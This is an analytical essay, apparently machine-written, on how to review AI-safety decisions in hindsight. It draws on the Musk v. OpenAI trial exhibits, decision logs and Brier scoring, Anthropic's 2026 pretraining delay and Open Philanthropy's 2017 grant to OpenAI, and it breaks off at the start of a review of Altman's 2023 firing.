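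In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is much better evidence of why OpenAI was founded than anything either man could say in 2026. But Altman was trying to interest a rich man who was known to worry about Google, so although the email shows which argument he thought would persuade Musk, it doesn't show how much that argument mattered to Altman himself.

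Other emails show what a published rationale can leave out. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI should announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced $1 billion the next month. It later said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Musk had also promised in the email to cover whatever other donors didn't, so the commitment may have been sincere. But a reviewer who had only the announcement would badly overestimate the money the founders could count on.

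In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, its research lead, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". This exchange complicates the argument that commercial pressure later corrupted the commitment to openness implied by the laboratory's name, since founders were already planning to limit that openness.

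Brockman's journal is more intimate and harder to use as evidence. In late 2017 the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a business with a declared social purpose). Musk's lawyers treated the journal as proof of deception. OpenAI published longer passages and accused Musk of distorting lines by quoting them without the context of the negotiations, in which Musk had himself wanted a for-profit that he controlled.

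The line could have come from someone planning to mislead a donor, or from someone refusing to give an assurance he might have to break. Knowing what Brockman then told Musk would help decide between these accounts, but the journal entry alone doesn't show that. People also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject, so a single entry is weak evidence of a settled plan.

### When the parties choose the exhibits

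In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones, so the record is less flattering than a company's own history. But the public mainly sees the documents that one side or the other chose to use. In the OpenAI case, the lawyers were arguing over whether promises to a donor had been broken. They had little reason to look for documents on whether founding OpenAI made AI safer, which is what someone conducting a post-mortem would want to know.

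Selective quotation can distort a record even when every quotation is genuine. Suppose the foundation's director wrote 200 journal entries about the AI company, and ten of them express doubt. If a hostile lawyer reads five of those ten aloud, the audience will conclude that doubt consumed the director, who mentioned it in only one entry out of twenty. A friendly lawyer could hide the doubt by reading five of the other 190. To correct for this, a reviewer needs to know how many entries there are as well as what they say, and should at least read the ones from the days before and after any quotation.

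Exhibits also expose people unequally. Brockman kept a journal, and colleagues who didn't may have had the same thoughts without leaving a record. A reviewer who compares founders by their exhibits will tend to be harshest on the one who wrote most candidly. Exhibits normally omit confidential legal advice and anything a party deleted under a routine policy before it expected to be sued. They may also omit facts that embarrass both sides, since neither has a reason to raise them.

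### What the verdict left undecided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits of the claim that OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, because the three-year time limit had passed. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

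So the verdict can't be used to claim that OpenAI kept its promises or that it broke them. It is even less useful for judging whether the founders chose well in 2015, a question the jury was not asked, so a reviewer can learn more from the exhibits than from the verdict.

Time limits of this kind generally run from when a person knew, or should have known, of the grounds for a claim. The jurors therefore had to judge in 2026 what Musk could have worked out years before he sued in 2024, which is the kind of question reviewers face in a post-mortem. They knew how OpenAI had turned out, which can make the warning signs look plainer than they were, but they also had Musk's emails, which were better evidence than his memory.

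### A decision log, field by field

Few AI safety decisions will end up in court, and reviewing them shouldn't require a court case. People keep a decision log to deliberately create the first-ranked kind of evidence, a dated entry written before the outcome is known that someone outside the argument can later check. The examples in this table concern the foundation's $2 million grant.

| Field | What to write | Example |
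|---|---|---|
| Options | Every course that was open that day, including partial ones | Fund the company, fund the university group, ask for a month, offer a one-year trial |
| Reasons | The two or three considerations that decided it | Outside testing before release is worth more than further university research |
| Probabilities | Forecasts that a stranger could mark true or false, with dates | 30% that the company breaks its promise within two years |
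| Real deadline | The date, who set it, and what happens if it passes | Friday, set by the company; nobody has asked for an extension |
| Cost of delay | The chance of losing the option, and what else waiting would cost | 20% that the offer lapses within a month |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, why, and what would change their mind | A programme officer wants to speak to a former employee first |
| Conflicts of interest | Money, friendships, jobs and reputations at stake | The director and the company's founder are old friends |
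| Signs of failure | Early events that would show the choice to be going wrong | No testers admitted after twelve months |
| Review date | A date fixed in advance, whatever happens | One year after signing |

Filling in the form can improve the decision as well as the later review. With the figures in the earlier calculation, the director was right to sign at once only if the chance of losing the offer was above about 67%. A director who enters 20% under "cost of delay" has therefore recorded a reason to wait, and the same form names a colleague who knows how to use the extra time.

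A log entry needs a date and the names of the people who made the decision. If they change their minds, they should add a second entry and keep the first, because a log that people can quietly rewrite is no more reliable than memory. The fields for dissent and signs of failure are the most likely to be left empty. A funder could have dissenters write their own part, since people who won the argument tend to make objections sound weaker when they summarize them.

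Setting the review date in advance keeps reviewers from choosing a moment that suits their verdict, though the date may still turn out to be a bad one.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average:

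Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the foundation's director had logged four forecasts about the company's first year.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
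| Outside testers get access | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The company hires a head of safety | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A second funder joins | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| The company's first report arrives on time | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.175. Without a log, the director might remember having given the testers only a 50% chance, the kind of drift that Fischhoff and Beyth found. The first error would shrink to 0.25 and the score would improve to 0.115, although the forecasting was no better.

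The formula rewards honesty. A director who believes that something is 70% likely, and is right about that, can expect an error of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

by saying so. Claiming 90% in order to sound decisive raises the expected error to 0.25.

Four forecasts are too few to judge anyone. A well-informed person who always says 70% scores either 0.09 or 0.49 on each forecast, and needs about 80 forecasts before their average is reliably distinguishable from the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. A log therefore needs many entries to show whether someone's expectations deserve trust, though a single entry can show what they expected.

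Open Philanthropy has a long run of recorded predictions because its staff often attach probabilities to what a grantee will achieve. Javier Prieto published the results in 2022 in *How accurate are our predictions?* By March of that year, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had scored 743. The scored predictions had a Brier score of 0.217 and were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a probability of 70% happened roughly 70% of the time.

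That score is only slightly better than 0.25, though with so many predictions luck would not easily explain the difference. Someone who said 68% every time and was right 68% of the time would get the same score, so a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know rather little about which grants will succeed. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it can't be compared directly with that of a funder who forecasts easier ones.

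Prieto points out two weaknesses in the data. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and the scored predictions weren't a random sample. Staff had not yet scored 602 (45%) of the predictions that were ready to be scored. If people are slower to score grants that disappointed them, the full set would look worse than the scored sample. Even a complete set would mostly measure whether grantees hit their milestones. Staff may never record the assumption behind a large bet as a forecast, such as that a seat on a company's board brings influence over its conduct, unless somebody insists.

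Still, very few organisations in AI safety have published anything comparable, and the result gives a reviewer reason to take a 70% forecast for a milestone in an Open Philanthropy grant file from those years seriously as an estimate.

### A sample log for a decision still open

A log is easiest to trust when nobody yet knows the outcome, as with Anthropic's recent delay of its next model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives reasons for the delay and asks Congress to slow the whole industry.

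The second column below gives the company's statements and, for conflicts of interest, press reports. The third lists what a reviewer would still want in writing before January.

| Field | On the public record | What the log would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Start in November, or wait until at least January; Amodei rejects a general pause | Whether anyone considered a longer delay, a smaller training run, or stopping other research too |
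| Reasons | The company wanted better alignment, and better security for the model's weights, than it had | The standard it set, and how far short it fell |
| Probabilities | The paragraph announcing the delay has none | The chance of meeting the standard by January, and the risk of theft or misalignment with and without the delay |
| Real deadline | January, extended if progress is unsatisfactory | Who decides, and by what test |
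| Cost of delay | "Very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart | The expected loss of lead and revenue, and what the idle computing power did instead |
| Dissent | The same paragraph mentions none | The arguments of staff who wanted to start on time, and of any who wanted longer |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November; Amodei is campaigning for legislation | Who took part in the decision, and what they stood to gain or lose |
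| Signs of failure | No safety or security incident prompted the delay | Events that would show six weeks to be too short, or wasted |
| Review date | January, by implication | A fixed date, and a second one after the model's release |

An announcement is a published rationale, so it belongs in the second rank. This one is also openly persuasive, because Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", which he wants written into law. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, so by his own account Anthropic benefits from looking careful. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That doesn't prove that the delay caused the rise, let alone that anyone planned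 it, but a log should still record that Anthropic stood to benefit.

Some readers suspected that the delay involved no real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter on the post pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models and the transfer of more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Those steps make an empty gesture less likely, but they don't show what the computers would have been doing without the delay. A training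 schedule from before the decision would settle that question.

How much the six-week delay achieves depends on its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. On this account, the effect is small because the research that makes later models stronger continues during the delay.

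Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's steps, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up while AI was rapidly taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

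The estimate of 2 to 3 days is consistent with Amodei's "very substantial", because he was describing the disadvantage to one company in a close race. The estimate also doesn't show that the delay has failed. Amodei's main reason was to protect and align this particular model, and six weeks could be enough to make a real improvement in security even if the wider field barely slows. But the estimate would be strong evidence against defending the delay as a way to give the world more time. A reviewer in 2028 could easily confuse these two aims unless somebody records now which one the company was pursuing.

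Outsiders can log forecasts of their own without access to Anthropic's files. They could estimate, for example, the chance that:

- pretraining of the next model begins before 1 February 2027;
- Anthropic publishes, before it begins, the security and alignment standard that it was waiting to meet;
- an outside evaluator states publicly that the company met that standard;
- Anthropic announces a further delay.

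Someone who gives a 75% chance that Anthropic will start on time will get a Brier score of 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it doesn't. Neither score would show whether the delay was wise, but the recorded forecast would stop the forecaster from claiming later to have known all along whether Anthropic would start on time.

### The costs of keeping a log

An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand the log. Brockman's journal shows the risk of writing candidly about a contested decision, and some companies' lawyers will advise them to write less. Sending the log to a lawyer doesn't solve the problem, because attorney-client privilege in the United States generally doesn't cover ordinary business reasoning just because a lawyer received it. Destroying a log once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties.

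Keeping poor records also carries legal risk, though. Trans Union's directors lost partly because they had little evidence that they had asked about the price. A board that had asked questions and recorded them, along with the answers and the reason for its deadline, would have been in a stronger position. A log is most dangerous to people who decided badly or dishonestly, but it can also hurt careful people, since a lawyer can read out the 30% risk they accepted and leave out the rest of the page. They can reduce that danger by recording the probability, the benefit and the alternatives together in one short entry.

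Leaks may be the greater danger at an AI company. A full log of Anthropic's delay would describe weaknesses in the security around its model's weights, which would help anyone trying to steal the weights. Those details could go in a separate file with fewer readers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They could read the file and, without publishing it, report whether it was complete.

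An organisation can also prove that it wrote a log by a given date without revealing the contents. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can make a different file that produces the same string. The foundation could publish the string on the day it signs the grant agreement, then release the log two years later. Anyone could run the program again and confirm that the log had not changed. However, a director could register one log predicting success and another predicting failure, then release whichever looked better. An outside party could prevent this by accepting only one entry per decision.

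The hardest problem is that people who expect a decision log to be read will write it for its readers. They may enter a 60% chance for everything, list only the conflicts everybody already knows about, or invent a mild dissenter to show that they listened. The log then drops from the first rank of evidence to the second. Scoring the estimates exposes some of this, because vague probabilities earn poor scores over time. Comparing the log with a sample of emails from the same week can expose an invented dissenter, which scoring can't. Participants could also enter their estimates separately before they meet, which makes it harder for a group to agree on a flattering number.

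Logs take time, and if an organisation required one for every decision, staff would soon fill the nine fields with boilerplate. An hour is worth spending on a $2 million grant or a decision to delay training a frontier model, but not on renewing a software licence. Funders and companies would probably do best to keep full logs only for decisions that are expensive and hard to undo, and to record a single dated probability for the rest.

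## Worked review: Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy hasn't released its internal file on the $30 million grant, so a review has to start from the rationale it published in March 2017. That rationale belongs in the second rank of evidence. It needs extra caution because OpenAI's staff read it before publication, and the person who investigated the grant checked the text but didn't write it.

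### What Open Philanthropy expected

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to give $10 million a year for three years in general support and to have Karnofsky join the board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

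Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It hoped to work from inside such a laboratory to increase the amount of safety research, make that research more respectable elsewhere, and be ready for events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

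Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant partly by its willingness to spend heavily on "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years. But it published no estimate of the chance that a board seat would change what OpenAI did, and it didn't discuss whether its support might speed up a dangerous technology or give OpenAI an unearned reputation for safety. Justifying a grant by a small chance of large impact requires estimating both the chance of success and the possible harms, because a smaller but more likely harm can cancel the expected benefit. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 has an expected benefit of 5, while a 30% chance of a harm of 20 has an expected harm of 6.

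Critics most often quote Open Philanthropy's statement that OpenAI's leadership appeared "highly value-aligned" with it. Open Philanthropy cited the leaders' attention to AI's effects on society and their concern about its risks. It also noted that OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous, but that OpenAI's later statements had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view. In a private email of January 2016, Sutskever advised becoming less open over time, which suggests that Open Philanthropy read OpenAI correctly on this point.

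It's easier to find out whether people worry about AI than how they will behave when money and control are at stake. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the founders' emails, including one that Brockman and Sutskever sent six months after the grant. They told Altman that they didn't understand his "cost function" and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted letting the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their own decisions. But in January 2018, Brockman was urging Musk to support more work on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The leaders' concern about risk was probably sincere, but Open Philanthropy's label left out their other motives. Open Philanthropy couldn't have read these emails in March 2017 because they were written later.

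### What critics said within weeks

Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed with people who thought the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. He argued that if OpenAI was giving up a seat for so little money, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

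In the comments, Hoffman turned this into something close to a forecast. He wrote that a year later, someone deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If Open Philanthropy's other safety grantees hadn't spoken out about OpenAI's problems, that person would assume everybody agreed.

The replies were sceptical. One commenter asked for evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. Another couldn't think of anybody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI was serious about safety. A third pointed out that the $1 billion was only pledged, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the cash. Hoffman answered that the grant would then be open to an earlier objection, that it substantially enlarged an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

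The third commenter was right about the cash. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of that. Hoffman's inference from the low price therefore fails, although OpenAI may still have valued the endorsement. The fallback objection is now the more serious one.

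Critics in this exchange named both the endorsement and the faster progress within weeks of the announcement, so people could have thought of these dangers in 2017. But because the critics wrote after the announcement, their posts don't prove that Open Philanthropy had heard these objections when it decided. Nobody in the discussion predicted that OpenAI would create a for-profit company two years later, or that Karnofsky would leave the board because of a rival laboratory.

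The number of written objections may also understate how many people had doubts. Years later, someone arguing about the grant online recalled being new to the field in 2017. They said they would probably have disliked the grant but kept quiet, assuming that respected people had subtle reasons for it.

### What people concluded later

The critic in the 2024 online argument said the grant was obviously bad from the start, because companies hardly ever turn down huge profits on principle. That's a reasonable generalisation about companies, but OpenAI was a nonprofit in March 2017, so the critic also needed to show that it was likely to become commercial.

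There is some evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was already in question when Open Philanthropy made the grant. In November 2015 Musk had suggested to Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would be a better structure. OpenAI says it realised in "early 2017", around the time of the grant, that it would need billions of dollars for computing. But OpenAI wrote that timeline seven years later, during a lawsuit about its structure, and in the emails published with it, the founders first discuss leaving the nonprofit model in July 2017. Someone who asked in March whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit might have got a revealing answer, or a sincere assurance that was no longer true by the summer.

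The critic also counted the board's failure to remove Altman in 2023 as proof that the grant had done little for OpenAI's governance. A defender replied that prediction markets just after the firing had shown a plausible chance that Altman would stay out. If he had, would the critic still have called the effect underwhelming? Another person wrote the day after the firing that the grant still seemed a good bet "as of 5:36pm PST". The timestamp tied that verdict to the latest news, although nothing about the 2017 choice was changing.

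Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the firing. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but not that OpenAI had been a negative force. He guessed that without OpenAI, another company would have taken its place and cared less about the risks. He also separated OpenAI's effect from the grant, much of whose purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall rating is hard to tell from the transcript. It has him saying he *doesn't* look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ...". The sentence makes more sense without the "don't", though one forum reader took the whole answer as a sign of deep uncertainty.

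Even on the favourable reading, this is a decision maker's judgment of his own decision, and in his answer he named no choice at OpenAI that the partnership had changed. Someone else recalled hearing an Open Philanthropy employee say that the grant had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a success or an excuse.

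### OpenAI with less money or less endorsement

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has argued that critics misunderstand what the grant did. After rereading correspondence from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without it at "effectively 0%". He must be right, since OpenAI had launched 15 months before the grant's announcement and spent $11 million in 2016. But few careful critics claim otherwise. As one person replied to him, they tend to imagine that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept a worse deal from someone else.

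ProPublica's figures help with this narrower question. The shares in the third column assume that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year.

| Year | Contributions | Share from Open Philanthropy | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | None | $11.2m | $2.6m |
| 2017 | $33.2m | 30% | $28.7m | $7.1m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | 20% | $51.5m | $2.2m |

Without the first two payments, which totaled $20 million, OpenAI's debts would have exceeded its assets by about $3 million at the end of 2017 and about $18 million at the end of 2018, assuming it neither replaced the money nor cut spending. The $20 million paid for roughly six months of work at OpenAI's average spending rate for those two years. That is a rough upper estimate of how far losing the money would have delayed OpenAI by the end of 2018, unless a cash crisis had driven its researchers away.

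Moskovitz thinks that OpenAI would have replaced the money, either by creating its for-profit arm sooner or by getting larger commitments from its first backers. The emails support the first possibility. On 21 July 2017, four months after the grant, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit business from 2018.

The evidence about the backers is mixed. Musk, the largest donor, stopped paying in September 2017 during the argument over control. Brockman's notes from that November, in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had provided 70% of the cash while people named on the website had contributed nothing. But *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that another backer, Reid Hoffman, paid for salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money.

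It's also unclear how much a lack of money limited OpenAI's research. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase the number of chips OpenAI used to train neural networks from 600 to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. One payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of that. But in November Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Both could be true, and a laboratory with no use for extra money may still slow down if it loses money it is already spending.

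A participant in the exchange with Moskovitz offered a simple model. Suppose that research is like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, and that each draw has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract serious investment. If OpenAI really had $1 billion, it would almost certainly succeed with or without Open Philanthropy's 30 draws. With the $133 million it actually received by 2020, its chance of success was

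1 − 0.99¹³³ ≈ 74%

and without the $30 million it would have been

1 − 0.99¹⁰³ ≈ 64%

So the grant would have raised the chance of a breakthrough by about nine percentage points. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had watched several funding rounds as a board member of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and found that investors responded to a good story and smaller milestones. The 1% is also invented, but the model still shows why both sides need to know how much of the $1 billion OpenAI could draw on.

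Less money might also have changed who controlled OpenAI. In the autumn of 2017 Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the planned company, and he later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders came close to accepting his first terms even with Open Philanthropy's support. With less money, they might have accepted, and it's hard to know whether that would have been safer.

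The effect of the endorsement is harder to estimate. One defender of the grant guessed that people motivated by AI safety had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, but thought most of them would have worked there anyway. If the grant was responsible for even 5% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by nine days to eight weeks, which could easily exceed the effect of the money. The public evidence that the endorsement influenced recruits is little more than people's impressions from conferences and job boards. Reading application letters from 2017 to 2020 would test Hoffman's prediction much better than asking the recruits today.

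A single estimate from these figures would be too precise, but the money probably moved OpenAI forward by between zero and a few months. Nobody has measured how much the endorsement added.

### What became of the board seat

ProPublica lists Karnofsky as a director in each year from 2017 to 2021. The 2017 filing names four others, including Musk and Altman. By 2020 there were eight directors, so Karnofsky's share of the board's votes had fallen from a fifth to an eighth.

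A director can have influence without many votes. Moskovitz describes Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. But the largest governance question of Karnofsky's first year was whether OpenAI should become a company and who would control it. The emails OpenAI has published about that dispute show the names of Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, but not Karnofsky's. In January 2018 Musk told the other founders, "The current board situation is very weak."

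OpenAI selected these emails to answer Musk's lawsuit and redacted some recipients, so Karnofsky may have taken part in discussions that remain unpublished. Still, Open Philanthropy had paid largely for a say in governance, and the best available records of the most important governance dispute show no sign that it had one. Board minutes from July 2017 to February 2018 would show whether it did.

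Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he left because of a potential conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother Dario. Forum users worked out that he had gone when his name disappeared from OpenAI's website. By then Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September and presented her as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University. No published document establishes that Open Philanthropy had a right to choose Karnofsky's successor, though it is natural to see Toner as one.

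Toner lost her board seat after Altman's return in November 2023, and the 2024 filing lists nobody known to have come from Open Philanthropy. One participant in the 2024 argument thought the mistake was failing to keep the seat, which might have been among the safety movement's most valuable assets. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the grant was meant to secure. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat was "for a few years", in which case it lasted about as long as planned. If Open Philanthropy wanted lasting influence, it needed an agreement about what would happen when Karnofsky left.

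### The missing three-year review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It planned to follow up on whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading AI research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed on the main issues of AI risk.

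An outsider can answer only the second question, and the answer is clearly yes. The evidence on the first consists of the vague recollections described above. On the third, the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which suggests serious disagreement inside OpenAI but doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of it.

The deeper review was due around March 2020. A forum user later searched the forum and Open Philanthropy's website for it and found nothing, and it appears not to have been published since. Open Philanthropy may still have carried it out, since it had said it planned to do the review but never promised to publish it.

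The forum user also noticed that Open Philanthropy had made no further grant to OpenAI, and took this to mean that the review had gone badly. Someone else gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI no longer needed a charity's money, because it had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and could raise funds from investors. But the for-profit arm made a review more useful, because Open Philanthropy had given general support to a nonprofit that was now attached to a profit-seeking company.

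### Was the grant rushed?

The published page doesn't give the date Open Philanthropy approved the grant or the name of the person who approved it. Moskovitz's reference to correspondence from around 2016 suggests that discussions lasted months. Open Philanthropy had at least one other option, which was to fund only safety research, as OpenAI had originally asked. It didn't explain publicly why it preferred general support, though a narrower grant might not have come with a board seat.

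No one has shown that there was a deadline. Moskovitz remembers Altman making a friendly invitation, with an attitude of "no worries if not". Moskovitz defends the grant and was recalling this years later, but his account fits the rest of the record. Critics who say that fear of imminent AGI hurried the decision also have to explain why the grant's rationale used a 20-year timeframe.

Two questions could have mattered, and each would have taken only a meeting to ask. The first was how OpenAI would pay for its computing after the first few years, and whether it would remain a nonprofit. The second was what would happen to the board seat if Karnofsky had to give it up. The answers would probably have changed the terms of the grant more than the decision to make it, for example by tying the later payments to OpenAI's legal structure. Open Philanthropy may have asked both questions and left the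 answers out of a page that OpenAI was going to read.

Open Philanthropy looked for other opinions. Its staff visited OpenAI and talked to several other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups. Its sources include an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex that questioned OpenAI's commitment to openness. There is no public sign that anyone argued against the grant itself, so Open Philanthropy only partly passes this test.

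The stakes were high enough to warrant a thorough investigation. Open Philanthropy could perhaps have stopped the yearly payments, depending on the contract, but it couldn't have withdrawn its endorsement. One of Hoffman's commenters suggested that the three years were a trial, to be renewed if the partnership went well. At $30 million, that was an expensive trial, but a board member who might leave after twelve months would have had little chance to earn anyone's trust.

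Open Philanthropy published no estimate of the downside of waiting. That would count against it if it had said it couldn't wait, but it didn't say that. By these tests, the charge of haste has little support. The remaining gaps are a few questions that nobody is known to have asked, and months more of the same discussions might not have raised them.

### Advice from inside the organisation receiving the money

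A conflict of interest explains those gaps at least as well as haste does. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It deserves credit for this, since few funders would have been so frank. Most later criticism of the relationships quotes this disclosure.

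But disclosing a bias does not remove it. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Their technical judgment seems to have been sound, because both laboratories went on to lead the field, and naming DeepMind did not particularly favour their employer. Their position matters more for the claim about shared values, because they would have been vouching for their own colleagues. It would also have been awkward for Karnofsky to ask his friends' employer for protection against its own future conduct.

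Open Philanthropy treated the informal ties partly as an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate. That's a fair point in a field as small as AI safety was in 2017, where completely independent experts would have been hard to find. Open Philanthropy could still have asked a university researcher with no ties to OpenAI to argue against the grant, or had someone other than Karnofsky negotiate the terms of the board seat he was going to fill.

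Open Philanthropy later lost the seat because of the same ties. A family connection to a senior researcher at OpenAI was an obvious reason why Karnofsky might one day have to step down, even though nobody in March 2017 could have been expected to foresee Anthropic. Naming a deputy would have been a precaution that took little effort.

### The verdict, part by part

The grant looks like a reasonable bet given what Open Philanthropy could have known at the time. Open Philanthropy picked a young laboratory that would become one of the most important in the world, and got a seat on its board when there were few other ways to influence it. The bet's weakest assumption was that a single friendly director would have much influence once OpenAI needed billions of dollars. I wouldn't call it obviously good or obviously bad, because the published case contains no estimate of the grant's main benefit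 or main harms.

| Part | Grade | Main reason | Missing document, and how it could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Fair | Right about OpenAI's importance, vague about influence, too trusting about shared values | The internal grant file. Explicit odds for influence and for harm would raise the grade; confident claims with no downside would lower it |
| Process | Fairly good | Months of discussion and no false deadline, but no published case against the grant | The grant agreement and meeting notes. A right to replace Karnofsky would raise the grade; proof that nobody asked about OpenAI's future structure would lower it |
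| Conflict of interest | Poor | Full disclosure, but reliance on advisers employed by OpenAI | The approval record. Evidence that Karnofsky stood aside and that independent advisers agreed would raise the grade considerably |
| Follow-up | Poor on the public record | Good questions set in advance, with no published answers | The 2020 review. A frank one would raise the grade even if it concluded that the grant had failed; proof that nobody wrote one would lower it |

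The grade for follow-up could change most easily. Without revealing anything confidential about OpenAI, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) could say whether the 2020 review exists and when its staff wrote it.

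## Worked review: the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

Altman's firing had a clear outcome within five days, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant took years to produce results that anyone could judge. Helen Toner and three other directors dismissed him on a Friday, and he had his job back by the following Tuesday. The directors had published almost nothing about their reasons, so most people knew the outcome before they learned why the board had acted.

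Most of the dates below come from *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), which draws on testimony and exhibits from the *Musk v. Altman* trial.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October | Directors are seriously discussing whether to fire Altman |
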